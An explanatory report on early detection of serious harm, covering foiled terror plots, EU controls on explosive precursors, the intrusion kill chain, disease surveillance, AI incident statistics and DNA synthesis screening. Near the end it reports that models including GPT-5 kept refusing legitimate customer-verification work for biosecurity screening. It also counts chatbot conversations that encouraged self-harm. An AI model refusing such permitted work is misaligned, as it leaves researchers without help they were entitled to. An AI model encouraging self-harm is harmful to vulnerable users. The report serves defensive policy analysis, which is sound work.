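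For each foiled plot, the researchers recorded the first clue that reached the authorities.

| First clue | Foiled plots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a specific plot | 29 | 43% |
| Link to known terrorists or earlier terrorist acts | 17 | 25% |
| Investigation of another crime | 12 | 18% |
| Report of suspicious activity | 10 | 15% |

Of the 29 reports of a specific plot, 12 were tips from the public, and another 12 arose because the plotter tried to recruit an undercover agent or informant. In six of the 12 criminal investigations, police were dealing with a routine matter such as a traffic stop or a parole violation. The public first noticed 20 of the 68 plots, state and local police 15, federal law enforcement 20 and intelligence agencies 13. Together, the public and state and local police supplied the first clue in just over half of the plots.

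The signs that counterterrorism training tends to emphasise were much less useful for detecting plots. A report of possible surveillance of a target provided the first clue in only one plot. Stockpiles of weapons or materials never provided the first clue, although most attacks need them and searches often found them later. Linking scattered records across databases, the "connecting the dots" that politicians demanded after 2001, triggered a full investigation in three cases. Dahl reached a similar conclusion from his own collection of failed plots.

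Counting clues in foiled plots gives something like P(X | H), and only for the plots that failed. The false alarms are in other records, some of which Strom and colleagues also examined. Their earlier project searched 1.3 million emergency calls from Washington, D.C., over 20 months. More than 40,000 of the calls concerned suspicious people or vehicles. Reviewers judged fewer than 200 potentially related to terrorism, and confirmed none. In Los Angeles, police flagged 1,374 crime reports in a year as possibly connected to terrorism. Those flags led to four terrorism-related arrests, or about one for every 340 flags.

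The FBI had received over 2.3 million online tips of all kinds since 2001. A unit of about 25 people handled them, with two people looking at each tip. If staffing stayed constant over those nine years, each employee read about 80 tips per working day.

Interviews with police officers and analysts showed that reports accumulate because local agencies passed one upward if there was any chance that it involved terrorism. The agencies rarely heard what became of these reports. Without that feedback, officers cannot get better at choosing which reports to send, and agencies cannot calculate their own precision.

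Some false positives also stay on file. The New York Police Department's stop-and-frisk database held over 2.5 million records, and the department had to remove people's names because many entries did not meet the minimum standard for inclusion, such as probable cause. Strom and colleagues warn that racial, ethnic, religious or ideological profiling damages trust among people in or near radical movements. This objection is practical as well as moral, because tips from the public and informants helped stop about 40% of the foiled plots.

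There were earlier clues in seven of the 18 executed plots. In four of these, the authorities dropped the lead or did not pass it on, and in the other three the attacker had already attracted official attention. In the remaining 11 plots, the researchers found no reference to any clue that could have foiled the attack. Dahl's policy brief for the Belfer Center points out that we cannot show in hindsight that acting on the earlier clues would have prevented the attacks.

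### Controls on explosive chemicals

A stockpile may never have been the first clue because few sellers knew what to look for or had any duty to report it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) imposes that duty for explosives precursors, which are chemicals that people can misuse to make explosives. Many also have ordinary uses in homes, farms or workshops.

The law bans sales of some chemicals above set concentrations to the general public, though a country may license people who can show a legitimate need. A business that buys them must prove its identity, state its trade and explain the intended use, and the seller keeps the details for 18 months. For these and a longer list of chemicals, sellers must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours of deciding it is suspicious, even if they refused the sale. They must also report significant thefts and disappearances.

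Five kinds of behaviour should prompt suspicion: the customer

- seems unclear about what the chemical is for;
- cannot plausibly explain the use;
- wants unusual quantities, combinations or concentrations;
- will not show identification; or
- insists on an odd method of payment, such as a large amount of cash.

Online marketplaces have the same duty to report, but they do not have to monitor everything, and they are not liable for what they miss if their procedures were reasonable.

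Under a reporting duty, a shop assistant has to guess whether a nervous customer is dangerous, and may guess wrong. A ban requires no guess because it applies to everyone, but it slightly inconveniences a very large number of harmless buyers.

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2018) lists those costs. Hobbyists and households lose access to some products or buy more of a weaker version, which requires more packaging and transport. Small firms and specialist suppliers suffer more than large ones because they have fewer other products to sell. The Commission expected little effect on the chemical industry's turnover and only slight harm to the protection of personal data.

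Evidence of benefit is mixed. The same assessment found that the previous law, from 2013, had reduced the public's access to these chemicals and improved reporting but had only partly met its main objectives. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018) reports that notifications of suspicious transactions had risen, but terrorists still used homemade explosives in most attacks in the EU. They had also developed new recipes, partly to get around the controls.

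Attacks with homemade explosives had taken place in several EU countries, but counting them makes the controls look less effective than they were, because the count leaves out buyers who gave up after a refusal. New recipes are more worrying, and attackers can also use published restrictions to learn which chemicals to avoid. The 2019 law therefore lets the Commission add chemicals to the reporting list quickly. In July 2024 the Commission began another revision, which might extend the rules to other high-risk chemicals, according to Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian summary.

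### The intrusion kill chain

Computer security specialists borrowed the same idea. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, worked at the defence company Lockheed Martin, which faced patient, well-funded intruders who came back again and again. They cite earlier military work that modelled an IED attack as a chain running from funding to execution, and they divide an intrusion into seven stages:

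1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and chooses targets.
2. Weaponization: the intruder packages malicious code in something deliverable, such as a document.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target, for example by email.
4. Exploitation: the code runs.
5. Installation: the code gives the intruder a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: the compromised machine contacts the intruder, who can now direct it.
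7. Actions on objectives: the intruder steals data or does whatever else the intrusion was for.

Conventional practice at the time began after the fourth stage, when a computer was already compromised. Hutchins and colleagues wanted defenders to act at earlier stages. They argued that an attacker needs every stage to succeed, so "just one mitigation breaks the chain".

This is true for a single attempt, provided that every stage is necessary. If a defender has an independent 20% chance of stopping the intruder at each of the seven stages, the attempt has only about a 21% chance of succeeding (0.8⁷). But an intruder who tries ten times against unchanged defences has about a 90% chance of getting in at least once.

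The approach Hutchins and colleagues describe depends on defenders learning faster than attackers change their methods. Intruders reuse tools and infrastructure because building new ones for each attempt is expensive, so defenders who study one failed attempt can recognise the next. Hutchins and colleagues describe three intrusion attempts by one adversary in March 2009. The third exploited a software flaw unknown to both the vendor and the defenders, but the defenders still blocked it because other parts of the operation matched the earlier two attempts.

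This is a single success, reported by the team that achieved it, and they might have had no case to report if the intruder had reused nothing. The case still shows why they studied blocked attempts as carefully as successful ones. A blocked email might contain a tool the defenders have never seen, and the intruder could deliver it another way next week.

### A lone user of an AI model

Counter-bomb doctrine and the kill chain both work best against a group that needs supplies and attacks repeatedly. Someone planning harm alone with a chatbot may need no supplies and attack only once.

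Plotters without accomplices have fewer people around them who might notice or inform. In *Building on Clues*, individuals were behind 35 of the 86 plots, and nearly 30% of their plots reached execution, compared with 16% for groups. Some would-be attackers gave themselves away by trying to recruit an informant, but a capable AI model can provide some of the help that once required another person. A user who describes a plan to a chatbot does send it to a company's servers, perhaps in more detail than any informant would have heard. The company has no such record if the user runs an open-weight model at home.

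The supplies an attacker needs depend on the intended harm. Fraud and computer intrusion require accounts and infrastructure but no chemicals, so no shopkeeper has a chance to notice the attacker. A biological attack still requires physical materials, and a seller may be able to check an order for them whether or not AI helped plan the attack.

Repetition is the hardest of the three to replace. Soldiers in Iraq could compare thousands of bombs, and Lockheed Martin could compare one intruder's attempts over several weeks. AI companies can do something similar with fraud rings and hacking groups that return under new accounts. A person who intends a single attack leaves no earlier attempts to compare, and what investigators learn from that attack may not apply to the next person.

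## Syndromic surveillance: detecting an outbreak before diagnosis

Even if nobody foresees an attack, someone may notice it soon after it begins. Health agencies try to catch disease outbreaks this early through syndromic surveillance, which means counting symptoms and the things people do when they feel ill, without waiting for a laboratory to confirm the cause.

A 1993 outbreak in Milwaukee that affected more than 400,000 people inspired syndromic surveillance. Investigators traced the outbreak to a parasite in the water supply and found that sales of antidiarrhoeal medicine had more than tripled weeks before health officials knew anything was wrong (Michael Stoto, *Syndromic Surveillance*, Issues in Science and Technology, 2005). People who fall ill tend to stay at home, try a remedy from the pharmacy and then see a doctor with vague symptoms, days before anyone diagnoses them. Agencies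 therefore track absences from school and work, drug sales, calls to nurse hotlines and visits to emergency departments.

A few health departments, notably New York City's, were already using syndromic surveillance when letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. The letters made it urgent everywhere, because a biological attack may go unnoticed until its victims become ill. *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* (Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues, 2005) reports that most statistical methods for spotting outbreaks then needed at least five years of past data. Newer methods could start after a week. By 2005 nearly every state and large city had a system or was planning one.

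Syndromic surveillance detects harm early, but only after it has begun. By the time drug sales rise, people have already breathed in the spores or drunk the contaminated water. It is therefore a form of outcome detection, and probably the best yet built. If it works well, there is less reason to act against people before they do harm. But like precursor monitoring, it looks for something rare among a great many harmless events, so the two share some difficulties.

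### How an alarm rule works

One widely used rule, known as C1, compares today's count of patients with the past week's. Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee (2008), in *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*, give the formula:

C1 = (Y − m) / s

Y is the number of patients with a given set of symptoms today, m is the mean daily count over the previous seven days, and s is the standard deviation of those seven counts, a measure of how much the count usually varies from day to day. The system raises an alarm when C1 is above 3.

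Suppose an emergency department saw 18, 22, 20, 25, 16, 21 and 18 patients with coughs and fevers over the seven days before an outbreak began. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 3, so the alarm goes off above 29 patients.

| Day of outbreak | Patients | C1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 27 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 28 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 31 | 3.7 |

With a threshold of 3, the alarm goes off on day 4. With a threshold of 2, it goes off on day 2, so the department gains two days. If ordinary counts follow a bell curve, the price is about eight false alarms a year instead of one every two years. (The table keeps the baseline fixed for simplicity. In practice the outbreak's first cases would enter the baseline and make later ones look more normal, so a variant called C2 leaves out the two most recent days.)

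False alarms are much more common than the bell curve suggests. Hutwagner and colleagues, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), tested five rules on 56,000 artificial series of daily counts. In the series that contained no outbreak, C1 raised an alarm on 2.8% of days, which is about ten times a year and some 20 times the bell-curve rate. One likely reason is that seven days are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably. After a quiet week the estimate is too small, so an ordinary Monday can trigger an alarm. C3, the most sensitive of the short-baseline rules, detected 82% of simulated outbreaks, compared with 60% for C1, but raised about 18 false alarms a year.

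C1 is also poor at noticing an outbreak that grows slowly. If the department sees 23 patients every day, C1 is only 1 and no alarm goes off. A cumulative sum handles this better because it remembers small excesses:

S(today) = max[0, S(yesterday) + x − k]

Here x is today's excess in standard deviations, and k is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from building up. With x = 1 and k = 0.5, the sum grows by 0.5 a day and passes a threshold of 4 on the ninth day.

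Fricker and colleagues compared the cumulative sum with C1, C2 and C3 after setting all four to give false alarms equally often. The cumulative sum did significantly better in every scenario they simulated, and they recommended replacing the other three with it. But they had first used a regression to remove weekday effects and trends from the counts that went into the sum, so part of the improvement may come from the regression.

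### How large an outbreak has to be

Stoto (2002), in *Statistical issues in syndromic surveillance systems*, simulated an attack by adding invented cases to real daily counts of patients with flu-like illness at a hospital emergency department. The hospital normally saw about three such patients a day. In the fast version, 3, 6 and then 9 extra patients arrived on consecutive days. In the slow version, the 18 extra patients arrived over nine days. Stoto, Schonlau and Mariano published the work in 2004 as *Syndromic Surveillance: Is It Worth the Effort?*

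| Simulated attack | Chance of detection outside flu season | Chance of detection in flu season |
|---|---|---|
| 18 extra patients over 3 days | Nearly 100% by day 3 | 3–19% on day 3 |
| 18 extra patients over 9 days | About 50% by day 9 | Under 10% by day 9 |

On the second day of the fast attack, the chance of an alarm was still only about 50%, even though nine extra patients had arrived, three times the usual daily number. In winter the threshold has to be higher to keep flu from setting off the alarm, so there is a good chance the software would miss an attack in January.

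Results on real outbreaks were more encouraging. In a comparison that Stoto describes in Issues in Science and Technology, one team searched 23 months of data from five metropolitan areas and identified eight outbreaks of respiratory illness and seven of gastrointestinal illness. Four research groups then ran their own software on the same data. Each group's best method found all eight respiratory outbreaks, two groups typically on the first day and the other two about three days later. They typically found six of the seven gastrointestinal outbreaks. But the thresholds allowed a false alarm every two to six weeks. The test also included only outbreaks that people had already found in the data, so it doesn't measure how many smaller ones everyone missed.

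False alarms also add up across places. Stoto imagines a system in each of about 3,000 American counties, each giving a false alarm only once in a thousand days. There would be three false alarms somewhere in the country every day, on average. If there were one real attack in ten years, officials would face about 11,000 false alarms for each true one.

An alarm does not identify which patients are part of an outbreak. If a hospital expects 50 cases of flu-like illness and gets 55, nobody can tell which five are the extra ones, so investigators must look into all 55. Health departments usually wait a day or two to see whether the numbers stay high, which uses up the time the system was meant to save. Publicity can also set off an alarm. In 2001, only five people in the Washington, D.C., area were known to have fallen ill from anthrax, but surveillance systems there went off because worried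 people crowded into emergency rooms.

A person has to recognise when the data have changed for reasons unrelated to illness. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) reports that the Delphi Research Group at Carnegie Mellon University, which supplies data to public health departments, therefore found fully automatic monitoring unacceptable. If hospitals change how they report, an AI model might take several days to adapt, whereas a human reviewer can find out what happened.

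A system can reduce false alarms by looking for something more specific. Fever combined with a rash is rare and may indicate smallpox, so a system that counts only that combination can use a low threshold, but it would miss anthrax. Stoto concluded that an attack large enough for the software to detect quickly might soon be obvious to doctors anyway, and that nobody had yet shown that syndromic surveillance worked against bioterrorism. He thought it might be more useful for tracking the arrival of seasonal flu, where a delay of a few days matters less.

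### What an early alarm can still prevent

The value of an early alarm depends on how much of the harm is still to come. Stoto compares an attack that exposes 90 people to anthrax with one that gives 24 people smallpox. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so an alarm can help only the 90 who have already inhaled it, and only if doctors can find and treat them in time. The 24 smallpox patients infect 72 others, who fall ill about ten days later, so even an alarm on day 10 could prevent some of those cases.

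Among harms involving AI, a gunman's single attack is more like anthrax, while a fraud ring is more like smallpox, because most of the ring's victims may not yet have been defrauded when the first one complains.

### BioWatch and Google Flu Trends

The U.S. government started BioWatch in 2003 to detect airborne pathogens before anyone felt ill. It put air samplers in about 30 cities, on top of buildings and in subways and airports. Staff remove the filters and test them for pathogens, which can take up to 36 hours (WUSF, 2015). A positive result would come after a pathogen was released, but possibly days before the first patient reached a hospital.

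By 2015 the network had cost about $1 billion and raised dozens of false alarms, because it could not distinguish harmless germs from the lethal ones they resemble (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015)). More worryingly, Congress's auditor, GAO, found that the Department of Homeland Security had not reliably established what the system could detect, so the absence of an alarm was weak evidence that no attack had taken place. GAO advised the department not to pay for upgrades until it had reliably established the system's capabilities.

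A biodefence commission later argued that patients arriving at hospitals would probably reveal an attack before BioWatch did (HSToday's *DHS BioWatch Can and Should Be Replaced Within Months, Report Urges*). That seems too harsh if the only problem is BioWatch's 36-hour delay, since anthrax symptoms in Stoto's example take eight days to appear on average. The criticism is fair if the samplers miss the release, or if city officials have seen so many false alarms that they wait for patients before believing an alarm.

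Replacing BioWatch has been difficult too. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) describes an earlier upgrade plan whose sensors confused pollen and dust with dangerous agents. DHS hoped that adding machine learning and other new technology would make such sensors work. Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reports that the department then paused the replacement programme while it assessed what the technology could do.

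Google Flu Trends failed in a different way. From 2008, Google estimated flu levels from what people typed into its search engine, which was faster than waiting for doctors' reports. Its engineers had chosen the search terms by testing millions of them against past flu figures, and some terms may have fitted only because people search for them in winter. The model missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, which began in spring. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) found that it later overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, partly because changes to Google's search engine had altered what people typed. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. A monitor that reads chatbot conversations could go wrong for the same reason, since each new version of the chatbot changes how people use it.

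### Sequencing sewage

Newer systems look for genetic material from the pathogen, often in sewage. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the DNA or RNA in a sample, so it can in principle reveal a virus nobody has seen before, whereas a standard laboratory test finds only the germ it was designed for. Nearly all the fragments come from sources other than the pathogen, which makes the pathogen hard to detect.

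In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (revised in 2025), Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated the yearly cost of detecting a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 at a single treatment plant. They used data from three earlier American studies and counted a virus as detected after 100 matching fragments. In a city of one million, the two targets in the table correspond to 10,000 and 100 people having caught the virus.

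| Method | Detect before 1% have caught it | Detect before 0.01% have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence everything in the sample | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $1.98 million to over $1 billion |
| First concentrate known respiratory viruses | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

The wide ranges come from differences between the studies, such as their laboratory methods and what else was in the sewage. The cheaper method works only for viruses on its list or close relatives of them, and it may make the system less likely to detect an unexpected one. Counting only patients with a fever and a rash involves the same trade-off. According to McLaren (2026), *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, success with aircraft sewage can depend less on whose waste is in the tank than on how many other microbes the tank contains.

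In September 2025, sequencing apparently detected a single child's measles infection in sewage from more than one million people in Cook County, Illinois. *Detection of a Single Measles Infection Using Untargeted Ultra-Deep Metagenomic Sequencing* (Poretsky, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) reports 43 measles fragments among more than 900 million, and those 43 matched the patient's virus.

The result gave no warning, because the data arrived 19 days after the sample was taken, when health officials were already dealing with the case. The researchers ran a more targeted test on four samples from that month, and only this one was positive. The 43 fragments would also have fallen short of the 100 that Grimm and colleagues required, and lowering that threshold brings back the problem of false alarms.

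Monitoring travellers may work better than monitoring whole cities. The think tank IFP proposes that the U.S. government spend up to $100 million a year on sequencing. Its simulations suggest that testing nasal swabs at 20 airports would reveal a new respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travellers had caught it, and that testing aircraft sewage at six airports would reveal it before 0.04% had. Both figures assume laboratory results within a day or two, compared with 19 days in Illinois.

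*Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) compared environmental sampling with wearable sensors and symptom reports, using a model built at RAND that was meant to capture the main features of a deployed military population. Environmental sampling detected a virus like early COVID-19 soonest, followed by wearables. Both methods had less of an advantage over symptom reports when the disease spread very easily, when infections developed quickly or when few infected people were free of symptoms. Symptom reports work worst when many infected people feel well, which made COVID-19 hard to detect.

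*The Value of Environmental Surveillance for Pandemic Response* (Nascimento de Lima, Lim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that finding a new pandemic virus sooner through environmental monitoring could cut first-year deaths by only about 11%, from 149 to 132 per 100,000 people. The estimated net benefit is still $1,620 per person, which would easily justify the programme. These results come from a model and depend on governments acting on the warning.

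### Why counts of AI incidents mislead

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch said at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Forecasting, Surveillance, and Early Warning* (2026) that surveillance for new threats should focus where they are most likely, while measuring how much disease there is requires a representative sample. AI incident databases, which are built mostly from news reports, can reveal a new kind of harm. But people often use them to judge whether AI is becoming more dangerous, which would require a representative sample of incidents.

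Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, apply methods from epidemiology to this problem. A count of incidents mixes together three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per unit of use × share of harms reported

If a database records 100 incidents one year and 300 the next, while use grows fourfold and the share of incidents reported stays the same, incidents per use have fallen by 25%. Most readers who saw only the raw counts would conclude that the technology had become more dangerous.

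Abraham and colleagues try to separate these quantities by correcting for late reports, dividing by a measure of use and adjusting for media attention. They then assign each type of harm to one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The phases resemble those that governments used for COVID-19, when officials had to act on incomplete case counts.

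The researchers checked the method on driverless cars, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile largely from the news, recorded at most four driverless-car incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, where 0 is no correlation and 1 is a perfect one. When the researchers assigned phases to each series separately, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

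So the news-based count was nearly useless as a guide to the official one. Incidents per mile driven fell, which the researchers take as a sign that growth in driving, not worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. But a fall of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274), so the data do not show that the cars became safer.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as one input. They show that someone reading the reports could identify Waymo's arrival on California's roads, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal after an accident in 2023. This is a weaker test than it seems because the researchers already knew the industry's history, and a panel judging the current month would find the task much harder. By their own account, they had also found changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each one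 was.

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI, have no measure of use equivalent to mileage. The researchers estimated use from the number of people who had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and gave less weight to older bookmarks. After these adjustments, risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The rise remained when they varied their assumptions. But bookmarks measure developers' interest and don't count people who make fake videos with phone apps.

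The choice of phase also depended on judgement. The six-phase rules classed deepfakes as "endemic and mitigated", meaning common but under some control. The researchers chose "unmitigated" instead because they knew of nothing that had reduced the risk structurally. That may well be right, but a government would respond very differently to the two labels. Such labels also spread quickly. An AI Incident Database blog post called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and within four days the Guardian ran a story that described the post as a study.

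*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with that paper, estimates harm and use separately and leaves a trend unclassified when experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Its case study uses the AI Incident Database to track American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025 because some of the 2025 entries covered many people. One of these drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A company can therefore make its product look thousands of times more dangerous by publishing a figure that its competitors keep private.

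Companies' counts of the accounts they ban for misuse need the same corrections. If a company bans twice as many accounts for fraud as it did last year, fraud may have become more common among its users, but the company may also have twice as many users or a monitor that misses less fraud.

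## DNA synthesis screening: checking orders at a point of supply

A company that makes synthetic DNA can act while a would-be attacker is still trying to obtain the material, whereas outbreak detection works only after someone has caught the disease.

Researchers order DNA by sending a supplier a sequence written in the letters A, C, G and T, each standing for one nucleotide, the chemical unit of DNA. The supplier builds the molecule and ships it. Nearly all of this DNA is used in ordinary work on vaccines, diagnostic tests and industrial biotechnology. But in 2002 scientists made a virus from synthetic DNA, which showed that the technology was dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first private efforts to prevent misuse to that experiment.

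### Why a DNA order is easier to judge than most signs

*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz) calls synthesis a "key choke point" because it is where a digital design becomes physical. Relatively few companies do most of the synthesis. According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026), members of one industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, screen an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis.

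A DNA supplier can also check the order itself by reading the sequence, which often shows which organism it comes from and what it does. A shop assistant selling a restricted chemical has to judge the buyer, because the chemical is the same whether the buyer wants to clean a pool or build a bomb.

Baum and colleagues built SecureDNA, a free screening system, and ran it on more than 150,000 sequences that customers had ordered from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. The system would withhold about 0.27% of them from a customer without authorisation, so P(X) is about 0.0027. If everyone planning an attack with synthetic DNA had to order such a sequence, P(X | H) would be 1, and an order for one would be about 370 times as likely as an average order to come from an attacker.

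That is a very strong sign by the standards of this field, although multiplying a tiny base rate by 370 still gives a low probability. The ratio is lower for biological attacks in general, since some would not involve ordering DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University makes this point in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science.

### How a supplier screens an order

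*Screening State of Play* describes the usual screening procedure, drawing on 18 interviews with suppliers and others in the industry. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether they belong to an organisation with a legitimate use for synthetic DNA. Software compares the ordered sequence with "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the closest match is a sequence of concern, a person reviews the order. The supplier may then ask for an export licence, or for evidence that the work is legitimate and the laboratory can handle the material safely, before shipping or cancelling the order.

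The sequence check and the customer check use different information, so they are more useful together than two classifiers that analyze the same chatbot message. A harmless order may resemble something dangerous for biological reasons unrelated to the customer's employer or publications. Most customers whose sequences are flagged can therefore pass the customer check.

The sequence check and the customer check are not fully independent. Scientists who study dangerous pathogens order sequences of concern for their work, so the customer check mostly confirms that they are specialists. It works well against a stranger with no laboratory, but is much less useful for judging the intentions of someone who has one.

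### How many orders raise a flag

*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, a 2024 article, puts the share of orders flagged at about 5%. SecureDNA's results are much lower:

| Result for real sequences | Share of all sequences |
|---|---|
| At least one match of any kind | About 4% |
| Match to a controlled organism or a human virus, after filtering | 0.85% |
| System would withhold the DNA without authorisation | 0.27% |
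| System would withhold it by mistake | 0.019% (30 sequences) |

Part of the gap may come from counting orders in one case and sequences in the other, since one order can contain many sequences. If each of six sequences in an order has an independent 0.85% chance of a match, the chance that at least one matches is about 5%. In real orders the chances are not fully independent, because sequences in the same order usually belong to the same project.

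About 70% of the matches in the second row did not require refusing an order. Most of these came from unregulated viruses that can infect people, which several suppliers had asked to have flagged anyway. The rest were benign sequences from regulated microbes.

Whether the remaining flags are false alarms depends on H. The system's precision is about 93% if H is "the order contains a controlled sequence", since only 30 of roughly 430 refusals were mistakes, but it is probably close to zero if H is "the customer is planning harm". Baum and colleagues expect that if the whole world used their system, it would wrongly refuse about four sequences and prompt about 50 legitimate requests for authorisation each day. That is roughly 20,000 flags a year, so even if one attacker a year also placed an order, only about one flag in 20,000 would be theirs.

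Such low precision can still be acceptable, because most flags lead only to a few questions and some paperwork. At €100 each, 20,000 reviews cost €2 million a year, so they would be worth the money if they stopped one attack a year that would have caused more than €2 million of harm. Many attacks with a pathogen would cause far more harm than that. This estimate leaves out delays to research and assumes that the review would stop the attacker.

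### Time, money and delay

Estimates of how long one review takes vary widely. According to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, a single flag can take several hours, because an expert has to decide whether the match is real and somebody has to verify the customer. At two hours per flag, a supplier with 100,000 orders a year and a 5% flag rate would spend 10,000 hours a year on reviews, the work of about five full-time employees.

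Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, timed two people as they checked 41 customer profiles. Each check took an average of 15.6 minutes and cost $14.04. They also cite a British analysis that put the customer check at £73 per flagged order, compared with £0.53 for checking the sequence. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumes €100 per flagged order but reports that some companies claim to do the check for $20. The $14.04 figure is lower partly because it leaves out any later correspondence with the customer, which can be the slow part.

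Assessing customers is therefore the expensive part of screening, and it has become a larger share of the price of an order. A £73 check can now cost more than the DNA itself. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* warned in 2017 that screening costs stayed roughly constant while synthesis became cheaper, and that ambiguous orders accounted for most of the cost of sequence screening. Baum and colleagues estimate that the price per nucleotide has fallen more than a thousandfold since 2002.

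For customers, the main drawback of screening is delay. Short pieces of DNA often arrive the next day, while genes usually take a week or more. A review of a few hours adds little to a week's wait, but it could double the wait for a next-day order if it runs overnight. RAND Europe's cost estimates include the value of research that screening delays, alters, prevents or drives abroad, but they rest on interviews and assumptions about how laboratories would respond.

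Some customers also wait longer than others. Acelas and colleagues point out that a well-known professor is easy to verify from public records, while a student, a new company or a researcher at an institution with little online presence may face a longer review. Researchers in poorer countries, who already have more trouble getting supplies, could lose the most.

### Why harmless DNA looks dangerous

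There are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 50 nucleotides (four letters in each of 50 places), so two of that length almost never match exactly unless the organisms they come from are related. A dangerous bacterium and its harmless relative inherited many of the same genes, including "housekeeping" genes that keep any cell alive and have nothing to do with disease.

A long DNA sequence usually contains enough differences to show which of two related organisms it came from, while a short one may fall entirely within a stretch that both share. Baum and colleagues explain that software that looks for approximate matches therefore flags more harmless DNA as sequences get shorter. Common laboratory tools also complicate screening, since about 0.45% of the sequences Baum and colleagues tested matched pieces of DNA that biologists use routinely but that originally came from a regulated organism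 or a human virus.

One remedy is to shorten the list. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* recommends databases that leave out housekeeping genes and other sequences with a known harmless function. SecureDNA goes further and removes in advance every fragment that also appears in an unregulated organism. All 30 of its mistaken refusals involved virus strains or laboratory mutants that were missing from the public database it uses for this filtering.

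The risk is that somebody wrongly judges a sequence harmless and removes it, after which no reviewer will see an order for it. Baum and colleagues report that their system missed none of the controlled sequences in their test, which is encouraging, but they were testing their own system on orders from ordinary customers. *Safety by design*, a 2023 review, noted that screening software had no widely available standard benchmarks. Without them, a supplier could measure the work its software created much more easily than the dangerous orders it missed.

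Suppliers can also reduce the work each flagged order requires by approving customers in advance. Under SecureDNA's scheme, a laboratory's biosafety officer certifies which controlled sequences its members may order, and the system lets those orders through while notifying the officer and the head of the laboratory. This spares specialists from justifying each order, but it relies on the institution to know its own staff.

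Language models may make the remaining checks cheaper. In the test by Acelas and colleagues, the best model had access to research databases and a sanctions list. It correctly decided whether to flag something 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the two people, who were coauthors rather than professional screeners. With only 41 profiles, the test could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 10 percentage points. Using the model reduced the cost to $1.18 per customer, including a human review of its report. Acelas and colleagues would still have a person decide whether to ship.

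They also had to exclude several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, that kept refusing the task because of biosecurity concerns. The models' safeguards had mistakenly flagged people who were trying to prevent biological attacks.

### Proteins redesigned by AI

Screening that checks orders against a list of known dangerous sequences can miss new ones. AI tools can now design proteins, the molecules that many genes encode, and a redesigned protein may keep its function while its sequence no longer resembles any on the list.

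*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) tested whether screening software would detect variants of known dangerous proteins. The Microsoft-led team generated more than 75,000 such variants on a computer and presented them to four screening systems, as heise online's *Study* reports. Thousands of the variants passed undetected.

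The researchers then worked with the software's developers on a fix. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier "thousands", which refers to all the variants. The detection rate also does not show how many more harmless orders the updated tools flag. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear how many would have worked.

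The developers updated their software before the paper appeared in Science in October 2025, which is a good model for handling such a discovery. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation, controls access to the sensitive data and code, so other researchers can apply to check the work without the details being public.

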